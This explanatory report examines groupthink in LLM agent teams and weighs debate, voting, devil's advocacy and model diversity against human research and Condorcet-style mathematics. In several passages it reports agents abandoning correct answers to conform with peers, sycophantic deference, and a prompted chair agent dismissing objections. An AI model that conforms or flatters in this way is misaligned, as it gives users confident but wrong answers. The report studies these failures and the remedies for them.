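# Structured dissent and model diversity as remedies for groupthink in AI agent teams

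## What is groupthink, and can a team of AI agents have it?

Groupthink is a failure of group decision-making in which members' desire to agree keeps them from critically evaluating what they are agreeing to. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, but its present meaning comes from the Yale psychologist Irving Janis, who set out a theory of it in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised the book in 1982. To guard against groupthink, organizations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the emerging view regardless of their own opinion, or set up a red team, a separate group that attacks a plan or conclusion. They also have several groups analyse the same problem independently, or recruit members who differ from each other.

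Developers now run groups of language models that work on a task together, and they have borrowed most of these safeguards. The safeguards make sense for these groups only if they can address the reasons the models go wrong together. They also need to work better than the simpler method of asking the models separately and counting their answers.

### Janis's theory

Janis looked for the causes of disasters in American foreign policy: the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. Able people made these decisions, but he thought they decided badly because the group kept contrary views from being raised and properly considered.

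EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Groupthink* lists cohesiveness, insulation from outside opinion, directive leadership and high stress as causes. Janis's own list is longer and ranks the causes by importance. He put cohesiveness first, meaning that the members like each other and value belonging, but he did not think it was enough by itself, since a close group can have a habit of arguing. He thought groupthink also required faults in how the group is organized (insulation, a leader who announces a preference before the discussion, no settled procedure for weighing options, members of similar background) or a situation that puts pressure on the members, such as an outside threat or a recent failure.

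He named eight symptoms. Members believe the group is invulnerable and unquestionably moral. They explain away warnings and treat opponents as stupid or evil. The other four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity, which matter most for what follows. Members censor their own doubts, and others take their silence for consent, so the group looks unanimous when it isn't. Anyone who objects meets direct pressure, and self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the group. A group in this state considers few alternatives, does not examine the risks of its preferred option and prepares no fallback.

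Janis's remedies follow from his diagnosis. The leader should withhold their opinion at the start, stay away from some meetings, and ask every member to act as a critical evaluator. Members should discuss the matter with trusted people outside the group, and the group should invite outside experts and let members question them. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting, preferably a different person each time. The organization should also have several independent groups work on the same problem.

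The theory became famous long before anyone had tested it much. In a 1998 review, Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself since the book came out. There were so few partly because something like an "illusion of unanimity" is hard to measure. Case studies have a weakness too, because an investigator who already knows that the invasion failed can find pressure to agree in almost any set of minutes. In a 1993 critique, Aldag and Fuller objected to the model's assumptions, such as that groups meet mainly to reach good decisions and that preventing groupthink will improve those decisions. Esser's review, also from 1998, found little laboratory support for cohesiveness, the condition Janis had put first.

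The role of directive leadership has more support. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) summarizes laboratory tests in which groups under closed or directive leaders considered fewer alternatives and fewer facts. Because the evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others, it is safer to treat groupthink as several separate mechanisms than as a single syndrome. We can then ask whether each mechanism occurs in teams of AI agents.

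### One question, a debate and a vote

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. An agent team is several agents that work on one task and can read at least some of each other's output. The agents may all run on the same model (a uniform team) or on different models (a mixed team). Agents that run on the same model can still give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each next word partly at random.

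The best-known way to make such a team discuss a question is the debate protocol of Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? (There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so 595 gems.)

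The debate starts with each agent writing out a solution to the question on its own. The program then sends each agent the other agents' solutions and the original question, with an instruction to use the others' work as additional information and answer again. The program can repeat this round, each time passing on the latest answers. In the example, the agents began with two different totals, 225 and 595, and settled on 595 after reading each other's working.

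Debate can help an agent that made a mistake in one step by showing it a solution without that mistake. But nothing in the protocol ensures that agents switch from wrong answers to right ones rather than the reverse, and Du and colleagues report that debates sometimes converged confidently on a wrong answer.

In independent voting, several agents answer the question without communicating, and the most common answer wins. If two agents answer 595 and one answers 225, the team's answer is 595, and the agent that was wrong never sees the other answers. When the votes are repeated samples from a single model, researchers call the method self-consistency. Du and colleagues used a majority vote among three agents as one of their baselines, running gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model.

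A vote also takes less compute than a debate. If three agents each answer and then revise once, they produce six answers instead of the three a vote needs, and the revisions require longer prompts. A fair test of debate therefore needs a matched budget, with the vote allowed as many answers, or as much text, as the debate.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong from listening

Suppose the team finishes with the wrong total and all three agents agree on it. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

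In one, every agent misread the question in the same way before seeing another's answer. Each took "35 fewer rubies than diamonds" to mean 35 rubies, added 175, 35 and 70, and wrote 280. Both a vote and a debate return 280, though the agents are probably more confident after a debate because each has seen two other solutions that agree with its own.

In the other case, two of the agents started with the correct answer, 595. The third answered 280 and gave a fluent explanation, and the other two changed their answers to 280 after reading it. A vote before the discussion would have chosen 595 by two to one, so the discussion caused the error. Giving up one's own answer for the one that peers state is called conformity.

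Both endings are shared errors, and an observer who sees only the final answers cannot tell them apart. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list them as two of six separate ways in which a group of agents inside one organization can fail. "Monoculture collapse" means errors that agents share because they run on the same or similar models, and "conformity bias" means errors that agents take from each other and then reinforce. The report distinguishes the two by whether the fault lies in how somebody specified the system or arises while the agents interact.

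Their two invented examples illustrate the difference. In the first, a bank runs five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, and fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model always misclassifies. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The agents would have made this mistake even without communicating. In the second, a panel of agents at a consulting firm plans a product launch. An agent with a strong bias towards social-media campaigns takes the lead, the others go along with it, and the panel drops trade shows from the plan. The panel might well have produced a better plan if its members had first written their proposals separately.

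The risks of monoculture and conformity also increase under different conditions. Monoculture is worst when all agents use the same base model. Reid and colleagues warn that buying models from several developers only partly solves this, because different models have similar architectures, overlapping training text and similar training methods. Conformity becomes more likely when prompts ask the agents to reach consensus, when a mistaken agent writes confidently, when nobody can check a claim against the facts, and when no agent is assigned to criticize. Conformity can also affect a vote if the agents can see how the others voted.

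This suggests roughly which errors each remedy should address. Dissent works on errors that agents pick up from each other, because a devil's advocate keeps an objection in view when the others would otherwise settle. It is weaker against an error that every member started with, because an advocate that is a copy of the same model misreads the question in the same way. The duty to object might send it back to the wording, where it could find the flaw, but there is no particular reason to count on that. Diversity works on the errors that members start with, since an agent on another model may read "35 fewer" correctly.

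The two are not fully separable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), reports that interaction can magnify agents' individual biases, create new ones, or overturn what the agents preferred alone. The task was a simple coordination game in which the goal is to agree, so this is evidence of influence more than of error. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu (2024) in which debates between similar models settled on the majority's view, so that a misconception from shared training data gets stronger as more identical agents join. A mixed team that starts with different answers can also converge on one through discussion. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) concludes from research on human groups that social influence makes people's judgments less independent, and that diverse groups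 do better only if they preserve their independence.

### Agreement without anything to lose

The advisers Janis studied kept quiet because they risked losing their place in the group, the president's goodwill, or a friendship. An AI agent has no career or friends and doesn't risk being excluded from the next meeting, so if agents still agree too early, there must be another cause.

Training is one possible cause of conformity among AI agents. Developers tune models to follow instructions and to write replies that human raters prefer, and Du and colleagues suspected that this tuning was why their agents were rather "agreeable". Reid and colleagues link conformity in agent groups to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy, which developers have found hard to control. On this view, an agent defers to a peer's answer much as a chatbot defers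 to a user's opinion.

The other possible explanation is more mechanical. A language model computes each next word from all the text before it, which in a debate includes the other agents' answers. Two statements that the total is 280 make a third more likely, whether or not sound reasoning supports them. In the theory of the spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority go quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look larger than it is and silences still more people. Models have no such fear, so *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) examines whether the statistics of text generation can produce the same pattern without it. Bai and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that silence in groups of LLMs needs a discussion history to anchor it, and that a persona (a character that the prompt assigns to an agent) does not produce it alone. That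 fits the explanation that the preceding text draws agents toward the majority answer.

The debate prompt also includes an instruction to use the other agents' answers, so some of what looks like conformity is agents following that instruction.

These differences affect which remedies are likely to work. Measures that make people feel safe to speak up should not help agents, which have no such fear to relieve. Withholding the peers' answers, or rewording the instruction that accompanies them, acts directly on the likely cause. Agents are also much easier to study. Researchers have to rely on memoirs for an adviser's private doubts, but they can look up the answer an agent gave before it read its peers' answers, and they can rerun the same discussion with one thing changed.

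Some researchers think the analogy is close enough to be useful. De Marzo, quoted in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, argues that a century of psychology on conformity and polarization can be used directly to anticipate how populations of agents will fail. Janis's term entered this literature early. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2023) put ChatGPT agents through three rounds of collaboration, found that conformity was widespread and generally increased from round to round, and compared its harmful cases to groupthink. It also counted beneficial cases, but defined these broadly enough to include agents that were right before the discussion and stayed right. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) drew the same comparison and built a benchmark around it, with separate rates for conformity and independence.

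*GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. Earlier work had mostly measured whether a single model gives way to others. Lin, Yan and colleagues tested whether a group-level phenomenon appears when agents interact, using a design based on Janis's theory and on groupthink experiments with people. Their five metrics cover groupthink and three things that tend to accompany it: group polarization (discussion pushes members further towards the position they already favoured), the spiral of silence, and pressure for conformity. They report that the groups of agents showed human-like groupthink dynamics, with systematic shifts in what the groups decided and the stances agents expressed. They also examined how task type, group size and the presence of authority shape the effect. According to Bai and colleagues, who cite the study, labelling an agent as an authority increased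 it. The paper proposes two ways to reduce the harm without retraining the models.

A shift in stance shows influence, but it does not by itself show that the group reached a worse answer, and Janis was concerned with the quality of decisions. "Groupthink" is therefore a fair name for premature, uncritical agreement among agents, as long as the term is not taken to mean that they share the motives of the advisers Janis studied.

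It is more doubtful that the rest of Janis's syndrome accompanies the agreement. Bai and colleagues simulated a spine-surgery department of seven agents, most of them running on DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro, and had it discuss 20 published cases. They kept the evidence fixed and changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. When the prompt ordered the chair to rule quickly and brush objections aside, it chose to operate at once in 93% of runs, against 57% for a chair without a persona. That mostly reflects following orders, but another version of the prompt described only the temperament of a person whose self-esteem depends on being right and who stops weighing evidence after forming a view. This version kept 57% of the effect on operating at once. The published treatments could not be treated as the correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the hasty decisions were worse.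 The chair did not, however, ignore red flags or drop the backup plan, which Janis's theory would have predicted next.

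## How well do dissent and diversity work in human groups?

Janis drew his remedies from case studies. Other researchers have since tested several of them in experiments, usually with students or managers who have an hour or two to settle a business case, choose a job candidate or agree on damages in a lawsuit.

Most of these experiments compare a group that used the remedy with a group that simply talked until it agreed. This comparison shows whether the remedy improves discussion, but not whether the group did better than a count or an average of separate answers. A few researchers tested that too, and their results are more useful for agent teams.

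### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Management researchers turned the role of devil's advocate into a procedure. Its best-known test is an experiment that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986. They gave groups of four MBA students a business case and split some of the groups into two pairs. One pair wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions. The other pair criticized both without proposing an alternative. The first pair then revised its work, and the exchange continued until all four students could accept the result.

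Other groups used dialectical inquiry, which means arguing from a rival plan. Suppose one pair wants to build a factory because it expects demand to grow. A devil's advocate would question the forecast. In dialectical inquiry, the opposing pair would assume that demand will shrink and work out what the company should do. The pairs then debate which assumptions hold up, and the whole group writes a plan based on those. The remaining groups discussed the case freely and looked for a consensus.

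Judges rated the written work of groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, the two conflict methods, above that of consensus groups. They also rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry above those from devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between the two, and again left group members less willing to accept the outcome. With all three methods, the managers made better decisions, decided faster and liked the process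 more as they gained experience.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that consensus groups did not significantly outperform even their average member. Groups that used devil's advocacy wrote better recommendations than their best member, and groups that used dialectical inquiry beat their best member on both recommendations and assumptions. Beating the best member is a demanding standard, because a group that votes may not choose that member's answer. However, the comparison sets four people's work against one person's, and it doesn't show how well someone could have done by combining the four separate plans.

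Researchers argued for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk's *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) statistically pooled a disputed set of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize his further meta-analysis, published in 1990, as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In many of the early experiments, however, a single person read a prepared critique and there was no group discussion.

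Later studies have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or worked from an expert's plan without any built-in conflict. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, although those groups took longer. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy while case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. I would give the experiments more weight,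 since case studies seldom have a control group.

Groups are not always dissatisfied with conflict methods, either. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the written case with a computerized business game, partly because they distrusted judges' ratings of a plan's quality. Their participants were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus. Dialectical inquiry led groups to spend more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko counted as better long-term planning, though spending more is not necessarily the right decision. The study had only four student groups and two groups of managers per method, so the result is weak evidence either way.

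The safest conclusion is that some organized criticism works better than an unstructured search for agreement, at least when the task is to judge a complicated plan and the plan's authors have to respond to the criticism. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that devil's advocacy improved decisions but also caused more personal friction, which could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. They recommend it only for teams used to constructive conflict. De Dreu and Weingart similarly warn that the benefit of disagreement quickly breaks down as conflict intensifies.

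### Assigned and sincere dissent

The experiments above compare an assigned critic with no critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked how an assigned critic compares with somebody who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation claim, favored a low amount, and learned from a first ballot that two other people agreed. In one condition, another group member, person B, also agreed. In the others, B argued for a high amount, either because B believed it was right or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance, so participants read exactly the same words from the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

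Any difference in those lists therefore had to come from what the participants believed about person B. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) write in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in their earlier comparison of the two kinds of dissent, a devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce the view they already held and did little to make them think in new directions.

One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the advocate thought. Nemeth and her colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know either way. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter, who objected unprompted, did better than all three kinds of advocate, including the one who agreed with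 the assigned position. This suggests that assigning an objection weakens it.

In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. A sincere dissenter might be persuaded, or might persuade you, which gives you a reason to examine your own case.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in groups that actually met. The study placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three, whose members either all preferred the same option or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and the study measured the strength of this bias. Real disagreement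 reduced it more than devil's advocacy did, and the groups' confidence partly explained this result.

These findings are consistent with the management experiments, because devil's advocacy can be better than no dissent and worse than genuine dissent. The studies also measured different outcomes. Listed thoughts and requests for information are steps towards a decision, and a group can think more widely and still choose badly. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that devil's advocacy also imposes a structure on the discussion, and this structure might explain the benefit. A group that has to list its assumptions and go through its plan again may find mistakes whoever objects.

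One drawback of sincere dissent as a remedy is that a leader cannot order it, and can only look for people who already disagree and make sure the others hear them. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a different answer that it gave before reading the other agents' answers, rather than an objection that its prompt told it to make.

### Red teams and structured techniques

A red team criticizes a plan from outside the group that made it. Someone senior enough to act on the findings recruits people who had no part in the plan, gives them the plan and its supporting evidence, and asks them to attack it, often from the position of an opponent or competitor. They report to that person, not to the planners. Unlike a devil's advocate, they don't have to contradict colleagues they will keep working with, and they have time to do their own analysis.

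The most famous case of structured dissent is also a warning. In the mid-1970s, members of a board that advised the American president on intelligence thought the official estimates of Soviet military strength were too reassuring. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outside panels review the same secret material that the official analysts had used and write competing assessments. Two panels assessed Soviet air defence and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. A third, chaired by the historian Richard Pipes and later known as Team B, assessed Soviet intentions. It concluded that the official analysts had badly underrated Soviet ambitions because they assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

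The value of Team B is still disputed. Its defenders say that it exposed an assumption the agencies had stopped examining, which is what a red team is for. Its critics point out that Pipes and his colleagues were already known for hard-line views, and the Senate's intelligence committee later objected that a panel chosen in this way could hardly have reached another conclusion. Several of Team B's specific forecasts, such as the number of long-range bombers the Soviet Union would build, turned out to be far too high. A later review inside the CIA found that the official estimates had also exaggerated the pace of Soviet rearmament. If so, Team B was pushing the agencies toward an even larger error.

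Team B was independent of the people it criticized, but its members shared an outlook. The members of such a red team can all make the same errors, and the person who commissions it may take its report as a correction when it is only another opinion.

One case can't show how well red teams work in general, and there are hardly any controlled experiments. Red teams' work is often secret, and when a warning leads people to change a plan, no one can find out whether the original would have failed. Researchers know a little more about the related "structured analytic techniques" that intelligence agencies adopted after their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraqi weapons. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every explanation they can think of, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and keeps the explanation with the least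 evidence against it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested that technique in 2018 on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained in it. The analysts estimated probabilities for a problem with a calculable right answer. The technique is designed to make people doubt their first idea, but training in it did not make the analysts more accurate. Accuracy did improve when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged the judgments of several analysts. A single artificial task is not enough reason to dismiss structured techniques, but the agencies adopted them on much less evidence.

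### Independent analysis

Janis's advice to have several groups work on the same problem separately is expensive, and organizations more often have individuals work independently for part of the process. In the nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed around 1970, members sit together but start by writing down their ideas in silence. They then read the ideas out one at a time, discuss them only to clarify them, and rank them privately, and the chair adds up the rankings. Writing first keeps early speakers from influencing the others' initial ideas, and private ranking means that members don't have to vote in front of their boss.

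The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for expert forecasting, keeps participants apart throughout. A coordinator sends each expert the same question, collects the answers, and returns an anonymous summary such as the median and range, often with reasons from those whose answers were far from the median. The experts then answer again, and after a few rounds the coordinator takes the median as the group's answer.

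Because Delphi starts with separate answers, researchers can compare its final result with a plain average of independent estimates. In a review of such comparisons from around 2000, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. These counts are encouraging, but they don't measure the size of the gain. Delphi also asks everyone to answer several times, so the comparisons don't hold effort equal, and the same effort might have gone into a larger panel.

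Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing showed in 2011 how exchanging answers can go wrong. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, on topics such as Swiss crime and geography, whose answers the students could guess but were unlikely to know. Each student estimated each answer five times and earned money for being close. Between estimates, some students saw no one else's estimates, some saw the average of their group of twelve, and some saw every estimate in their group.

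When students could see one another's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate. The narrower range was often a worse guide to the truth, because the right answer was more likely to lie near its edge or outside it. Yet the students grew more confident. An observer who took close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted these groups more at the end than at the beginning, without good reason.

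Delphi does well and Lorenz's students did not, although both involve people revising their estimates after seeing a summary of what others think. One likely explanation is a difference in who changes their estimates. If the people who know most keep theirs while the rest shift towards them, revision improves the group's answer, but if everyone moves towards the middle, it only makes the answers more alike. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found support for this in 2017 in online networks, where more accurate participants changed their estimates less, and groups whose members had equal influence became more accurate after exchanging estimates. When one person at the centre had most of the influence, the result depended on whether that person was right.

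Delphi panels may also benefit from sharing reasons, which help an expert judge an estimate that differs from their own. Lorenz's students saw only numbers. Whether or not the experts share reasons, the coordinator keeps the first round of separate answers and can return to it if later rounds seem to have produced only agreement.

### Diverse membership

A group can use what its members know only if they mention it. In 1985 Stasser and Titus devised a test of whether they do, now called a hidden profile. The experimenters divide the relevant facts among the members so that each member's share points to the wrong option, while all the facts together point to the right one. In a summary by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 83% of the groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split up.

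Independent voting fails by design on this type of problem. If everyone's private information favours the wrong candidate, the votes will too, and asking more people who hold the same information makes the wrong result more certain. The members have to talk, but discussion tends to go wrong in two ways. Groups negotiate over members' initial preferences before going through the facts. And when they do discuss facts, they dwell on the ones everybody already has, because more people can bring those up, and on the ones that support what the speaker already prefers.

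In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose members started with different preferences found the right answer 12% of the time, against 24% for groups that started in agreement. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a design that could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right, which earlier studies had mixed up. One member is more likely to be right when members disagree, so better decisions might come from that person and not from the disagreement.

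The participants were students in three-person groups who had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. All three members received all the bad points of the best candidate and all the good points of the others, but each received only some of the best candidate's good points and the others' bad points. The best candidate therefore looked worse than the other three to each member. The students read their information and stated a preference, and the experimenters then used those preferences to form the groups. The experimenters told the students that members had different information and that there was a correct choice.

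| How the group started | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Same wrong preference | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different preferences, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different preferences, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, and it helped much more when one member was right. It made no difference whether the members were split two to one or all wanted different candidates. Disagreement may have helped by making groups discuss the candidates more thoroughly. In videotaped discussions, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members told each other whom they preferred and chose him without mentioning any facts.

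The gain from disagreement among wrong members, from 7% to 26%, is only just statistically significant, and three-quarters of those groups still failed. The larger gain also needs caution, because so few students preferred the best candidate beforehand that the experimenters could not form the groups with a correct member entirely at random. This is still the clearest evidence in the human literature that discussion can correct an error that a vote would have confirmed. In most of these groups, a vote before the discussion would have chosen a wrong candidate, and in the rest it could have chosen the right one only through a lucky tie-break.

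Devil's advocacy may also help with hidden profiles. Waddell and colleagues found that it led to better decisions than free discussion, though they note that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the facts are more thoroughly hidden. An advocate can ask for facts that favour a neglected candidate, but only someone who knows those facts can provide them.

These experiments concern diversity of information and opinion. Organizations often call a team diverse because its members differ in age, sex or ethnicity, which are at best indirect signs of what someone knows about a decision. In 2024 Wallrich and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 600 reports on teams, covering diversity in demographics, in job-related background such as training and function, and in how members think. All three were associated with slightly better performance, but every correlation was below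 0.1, so each accounted for less than one percent of the variation in performance between teams. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex and creative work.

Differences matter much more in the airline experiment than in real teams because the experimenters made sure that each member had relevant facts that the others lacked. In an ordinary team, an engineer and an accountant may know different things that have no bearing on the current decision, or they may both be relying on the same report. De Dreu and Weingart describe related findings from research on team decisions, in which members whose recommendations were uncorrelated were more valuable as a unit than members who usually recommended the same thing. On this account, the important difference is in the mistakes people make, which one can check from their past answers instead of guessing from their backgrounds.

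### A language model as the devil's advocate

People who play devil's advocate for a group may feel they are risking their place in it, and they often argue badly for positions they don't hold. Several researchers have therefore given the job to a language model. Because the model joins a group of humans in these experiments, they test whether people respond to an artificial critic, but not how other models would respond.

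In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues recruited 350 people, who worked in 120 small groups. Each group read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group in a chat, and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. On the cases used in the experiment, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

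The devil's advocate was GPT-3.5-turbo, in four versions. It argued against either the group's majority or RiskComp's prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. In the versions that took part throughout, the software checked whether the writer of each message was analysing the case, and then whether the writer agreed with the view the advocate was meant to attack. The model replied only if both were true, with a question or a challenge to the writer's reasoning.

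Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations and its confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.27, so with four versions tested, it could easily be due to chance. The gain appeared mainly on the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, and Chiang and colleagues found no clear drop in how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The two advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect, but only 17 groups worked with the interactive one, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

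Members' impressions would have been a poor guide to accuracy, since people in the most accurate condition rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. As in the management experiments of the 1980s, groups whose reasoning has been challenged tend to feel that things went badly. A manager relying on satisfaction surveys would probably drop the one advocate that may have worked.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which disagreement carries a risk. The researchers put 96 people in Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" who could grant or refuse a bonus to one "junior". Each group had to choose whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and the researchers' instructions led the seniors to prefer a cautious option and the junior a bold one.

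Each group made one decision without AI and another with help from GPT-4o, which read the discussion and posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel, which was meant to let the junior speak up without revealing that anyone in the group disagreed.

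The plain counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and the juniors more satisfied. The private channel made the juniors participate more but feel less safe and less satisfied, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had expected. They warn that such a system can lead a group to discount human dissent, because the seniors see only one more objection from a machine. The tasks had no correct answer, so whether either version improved the decisions is unknown. Overall, the groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time.

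## When does a second opinion reduce a team's errors?

Asking more agents helps only if they tend to make mistakes on different questions. A few formulas describe how much it helps, and researchers who compare debate with voting use them to decide what to measure.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and adding more such agents raises this towards 100%.

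*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this result: there are two options, the voters are equally accurate, each is right more often than wrong, and each votes without influence from the other voters or any outside factor. If each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

When a question has many possible answers, a vote can be right even if most agents are wrong. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing agent teams fairly with single models, shows that a vote among many independent agents finds the right answer as long as that answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of agents get the treasure-chest problem right, the correct total of 595 wins when the other 60% give many different totals, but loses when they all misread the question in the same way.

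For agents that run on the same model, independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose each of the three agents is right 70% of the time on both halves of a set of yes/no questions, but they always give the same answer as each other on the first half and answer independently on the second. A majority vote is then right 70% of the time on the first half and 78.4% on the second, or 74.2% overall. This is half the improvement that voting would bring if the agents answered every question independently.

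A unanimous answer is less reliable when agents share answers than when they work independently. Three independent agents are all wrong on 2.7% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. With shared answers, all three are wrong on about 16% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right only 76% of the time.

A close vote is less reliable than a lopsided one, even when the voters are independent. In an example from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. For such advisers, only the margin matters, so a vote of eight to six is no better evidence than a vote of two to none.

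### The effective number of independent voters

Few teams share answers as neatly as the one above, so researchers need to measure how far real agents are from independence. They usually start by scoring each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0.

If an agent scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is right with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. The average score of n independent agents has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent because of this smaller variance. When the average score is usually close to 0.7, it seldom falls below 0.5, where the majority is wrong.

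Now let r be the correlation between any two agents' scores. It is 0 if knowing that one agent is right tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. To get the variance of the average, add the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances between agents, each equal to r × p(1 − p), and divide by n². This gives

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

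The effective number of independent voters is the number of fully independent agents whose average would have the same variance. Setting the expression above equal to p(1 − p) divided by that number gives

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example with shared answers, r is 0.5, so the three agents count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent voters. Ten such agents count as 1.8 and a hundred count as 1.98. The number never exceeds 1/r, however many agents join, so the limit is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.2.

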